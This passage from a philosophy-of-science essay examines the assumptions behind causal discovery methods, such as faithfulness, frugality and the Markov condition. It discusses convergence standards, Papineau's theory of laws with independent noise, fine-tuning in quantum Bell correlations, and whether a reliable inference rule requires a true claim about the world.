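In the last group, any method that meets the standards must fail. Hesslow's example with exact cancellation also belongs there. The theorem therefore supports using a method that is certain to reach the wrong conclusion about the pill in the long run, because a method that got this case right would do worse by the three standards in other cases.

The result gives researchers a reason to prefer faithful graphs without implying that real systems tend to be faithful. Lin presents the same approach as an answer to a more general problem, in which even infinite data of the available kind leave a useful truth undecided. But the argument depends on the value of local uniformity, which requires a method to stay accurate when the causal strengths shift slightly. That matters if they could shift. If a regulator keeps a system exactly in balance, the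 nearby distributions never occur, so a guarantee about them is of little use to someone studying that system.

A more serious objection is that convergence implies nothing about the graph a researcher has today. Any method that meets the three standards would still meet them if it were changed to return the graph with no arrows for every sample smaller than a billion, because the standards concern only what happens as the sample grows without limit. The changed method would be useless to almost every scientist. Local uniformity does guarantee a sufficient sample size, but that size depends on the true graph and distribution, which the researcher does not know.

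Lin and Zhang describe their standards as necessary but not sufficient for a good method, so other standards could rule out the absurd method. Counting retractions helps in one respect, because it penalises a method for starting with an arrow the data do not yet require. But neither theory gives the probability that a present conclusion is true. To calculate it, researchers need assumptions about which causal structures and strengths are common.

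### Laws with independent noise

The most ambitious way to supply such assumptions would be to show that they follow from what causation is. Papineau thinks we should be able to explain the possibility of causal inference, which Pearl has called "a gift from the gods".

Papineau's earlier view, that causal structure is just a pattern of correlations, makes faithfulness true by definition. On one version of it, A causes B if and only if:

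- A and B are correlated;
- everything correlated with A is also correlated with B;
- something correlated with B is not correlated with A.

Suppose anxiety and weight are independent causes of high blood pressure. On one view, anxiety counts as a cause because weight is correlated with blood pressure but not with anxiety. Papineau now rejects this view because it makes Hesslow's example impossible.

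On the theory that he now defends, X causes Y if and only if X comes before Y in a recursive set of deterministic laws whose noise terms are independent of one another. The independence of the noise gives the laws their direction. Suppose that, with suitable units,

Blood pressure = Weight + Anxiety + U,

where weight, anxiety and U are independent. One can rearrange the equation to make weight depend on blood pressure, with −(Anxiety + U) as the noise term, and can do the same for anxiety, with −(Weight + U). Algebraically nothing has changed, but the two new noise terms both contain U, so they are correlated. The rearranged laws do not qualify, and blood pressure does not count as a cause of weight or anxiety.

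This does not rule out every reversal. If all the variables are normal and have a variance of 1 apart from blood pressure, these equations reproduce the same distribution:

- Weight = (1/3) × Blood pressure + V
- Anxiety = (1/2) × Blood pressure − (1/2) × Weight + W

V and W are independent of each other and of blood pressure, so the equations pass the test even though they reverse the direction of causation. Papineau accepts that such systems can be contrived, and lists reasons to exclude them. Some are not genuinely lawlike, some do not fit into larger systems of laws, and some blur the distinction between large-scale and microscopic quantities. The last reason seems to apply here, since W equals half of anxiety minus half of the original noise. But if such systems have to be excluded, independent noise terms are not enough to fix the direction of causation. The theory also needs an account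 of which quantities and laws are natural, and Papineau leaves that account for a forthcoming book.

If the theory is right, it supports different razors to different degrees. The Markov condition follows for any quantities that such laws govern, so it is a true claim within that domain. Papineau finds some evidence in physics that the domain is large. Standard explanations of why heat spreads or gases mix also combine deterministic laws with independent microscopic starting conditions, and such processes occur everywhere.

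Faithfulness does not follow from the theory. Papineau expects it to hold only as a general tendency, because exact cancellation would be a fluke. But whether it is a fluke depends on how the coefficients in the laws got their values, as the examples of regulated and evolved systems showed. The theory gives no support to frugality, since laws with independent noise can connect every variable to every other.

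Naftali Weinberger, Porter Williams and James Woodward take a less ambitious approach in *The Worldly Infrastructure of Causation*. They ask which features of the world make causal reasoning successful, without trying to define causation by those features. This approach suits razors well, because a feature can support an assumption in some fields and not in others. For example, unconnected mechanisms would support faithfulness among the side effects of a drug, but not in the control of body temperature.

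### Fine-tuning and Bell correlations

In one case from quantum mechanics, following a razor and believing it lead to different conclusions. Entangled photons produce correlations that no state of their shared source can explain in the ordinary way. One could try to explain them by adding another influence, such as an effect of the first photon's result on the second. Wood and Spekkens (2012), in *The lesson of causal discovery algorithms for quantum correlations*, argue that every such explanation needs fine-tuning. Their argument covers faster-than-light influences, influences that travel backwards in time without forming a loop, and hidden causes of the experimenters' choices.

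Experimenters cannot use the photons to send messages, so the setting of the first polariser must make no difference to the overall results at the second. Suppose the first photon passes its polariser half the time, and the second photon then does the same as the first with probability cos² d, where d is the difference between the two angles. The second photon passes with probability

0.5 × cos² d + 0.5 × (1 − cos² d) = 0.5,

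whatever the angles are. But this works only because the first photon's chance is exactly one half. If it were 0.6, the second photon would pass 60% of the time when the angles matched and 45% of the time when they differed by 60°. Someone could then send a message faster than light by turning the first polariser. The graph contains a path from the first angle to the second result, so the independence between them depends on the exact value of a parameter, and the graph is not faithful.

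Anyone who follows the faithfulness rule must reject every explanation of this type. Pearl defends the rule, as Wood and Spekkens recall, by pointing out that someone who sees a chair infers that there is one chair, not two with the first exactly hiding the second. In the same way, a physicist might infer that no hidden influence lies behind the photons' results, and conclude that the ordinary framework of causal graphs does not apply. Some physicists have therefore developed quantum causal models, which change the Markov condition so that the shared source can account for the correlations.

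But a finely tuned explanation could still be true. In the de Broglie–Bohm theory, distant particles influence each other, but nobody can use this influence to send messages if, as the theory assumes, the particles' positions have settled into a particular statistical distribution, much as the molecules of a gas do. If the theory is right, the independence has a physical cause, and a rule against fine-tuning would have led physicists away from the truth.

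Almada and colleagues (2016) made a similar reply in *Are Retrocausal Accounts of Entanglement Unnaturally Fine-Tuned?* They examined a model in which influences travel backwards in time. Changing the model's one free parameter makes its other predictions depart from quantum theory, but messages stay impossible. They traced this to a symmetry in the model and argued that symmetry is an acceptable source of fine-tuning. Physicists already accept that symmetries explain many exact equalities, so this reply seems reasonable if there is independent evidence for the symmetry.

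Razors that always leave a candidate behave differently here. Suppose each experimenter chooses at random between 0°, 60° and 120°, and researchers apply frugality to the two angles and two results. For any given angle at the first polariser, the results match

(1 + 1/4 + 1/4) / 3 = 1/2

of the time on average, so one result and one angle give no information about the other result. In fact, any three of the four variables are independent of one another, although all four together are not. A Markovian graph must therefore give one variable all three of the others as parents. Frugality and P-minimality both leave the same four graphs, one for each choice of that variable.

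In two of these graphs, an angle is an effect of the photons' results. The experimenters can discard those two because they know that they chose the angles at random. In each of the others, a photon's result depends directly on the distant polariser. Frugality therefore yields an influence between distant measurements with no warning that anything unusual is happening, whereas faithfulness provides that warning by rejecting every graph. Physicists who treated frugality as a claim about nature would have a reason to believe in the influence, while those who treated it only as a rule could take the result as a sign that they had applied it outside its proper domain.

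### Choosing a razor for a purpose

Lam proposes to judge a razor by how far it narrows the candidates for a given purpose, rather than look for a single correct reading. This follows Woodward's view that causal concepts serve the goals of the people who use them. Lam compares razors to give researchers "a menu of possibilities" and leaves the choice to them.

Researchers do have different purposes: some need every arrow, others need only an equivalence class, and some will accept less accuracy for more speed. A geneticist who will test every proposed arrow in the laboratory can use a rule that often goes wrong, since a false arrow leads only to one failed experiment. A regulator deciding whether to withdraw a drug needs a more reliable rule, because a false arrow could lead to deaths.

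This explains why two researchers with the same data might properly use different razors. It also partly answers the charge that the field chooses its assumptions by convention, since a stated purpose is a better reason than habit. But a purpose determines only how serious an error is. To decide whether to accept a razor, the regulator also needs to know how often it leads to errors, which depends on how drugs and bodies work.

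A more radical pragmatism would deny that any further fact could make the razor correct. In *Empiricism, Semantics, and Ontology* (1950), Rudolf Carnap distinguished questions within a framework of concepts from questions about whether to adopt the framework. We can prove within arithmetic that there is a prime number between 10 and 12, but Carnap held that whether to talk about numbers at all is a practical decision, and that neither answer is true or false.

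One could treat causal assumptions in the same way. Within a framework that includes the Markov condition and faithfulness, data can show that X causes Y. Whether true graphs are really faithful would be a question about the framework from outside, and the only sensible answer would concern how useful the framework is. This view has some appeal for the Markov condition. Researchers who find an unexplained correlation usually look for a missing common cause and do not consider giving up the condition, which suggests that they treat it as part of what they mean by a causal explanation.

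The view is much less plausible for faithfulness. If doctors gave the pill to some women and a different, equally effective contraceptive to others, they could find out whether the pill directly raises the risk of thrombosis. If it did, and the two effects cancelled in the original population, the experiment would show that faithfulness had failed there. Someone who has adopted the framework would have to accept this result too, so whether faithfulness holds is not a matter of choice, even when observational data leave the question open.

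### Whether a reliable rule needs a true claim

The methodological arguments defend rules without assuming that the matching claims are true, but a rule cannot be right more often than its matching claim is true. Each rule returns only graphs with a certain property, so it can return the true graph only when the true graph has that property. If the true graph is frugal in 700 of 1,000 systems, someone who always chooses a frugal graph will be wrong in at least 300.

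With limited data, the graph must have the property relative to the independences inferred from the tests, which may differ from the true ones. The faithfulness rule is then reliable only if something closer to strong faithfulness holds.

A razor can be true as a claim about the world without being a reliable rule of method. In the bell example, the true graph is frugal but ties with two others, so a researcher who picks one of the three at random will usually be wrong.

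A rule can therefore be reliable only if some matching claim is true in most of the systems to which people apply it. The claim does not have to be a universal law, and it can be true in one field and false in another. In Pearl's example, inferring a single chair is reliable in most rooms because chairs rarely line up exactly with the observer's eye. In a warehouse where workers arrange chairs in straight rows, the same inference would often be wrong.

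Sometimes a weaker claim about the world is enough to justify a rule. In the example from Kugler and colleagues where one variable only reverses the sign of another's noise, researchers who use the faithfulness rule miss an arrow but can still predict the effects of ordinary interventions. If they want only such predictions, the rule can be reliable even when the true graph is unfaithful, provided the missing arrows don't change the effects of the interventions they have in mind.

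Kelly, Mayo-Wilson, Lin and Zhang avoid this connection by showing that a rule is the best available by some standard other than reliability. A rule can be the best in this sense even if it is usually wrong at every sample size anyone will reach. That may be reason enough to follow the rule when the alternative is to choose a graph arbitrarily, but it is not a reason to believe the graph the rule selects.

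In practice, the rule and the claim are hard to keep apart. Lin and Zhang consider methods that meet a slightly stronger version of their standards and use independence tests that eventually settle on the right answers. They prove that, with probability 1, the outputs of the method and the tests will eventually imply that the true graph is P-minimal, even when it is not. So an investigator who adopts P-minimality only as a rule, but believes each graph the method produces, will end up committed to the claim that the true graph is P-minimal. To avoid this, the investigator has to treat the graph as a hypothesis to test by experiment. In Hesslow's example, that would mean comparing two contraceptives before telling anyone that the pill is harmless.
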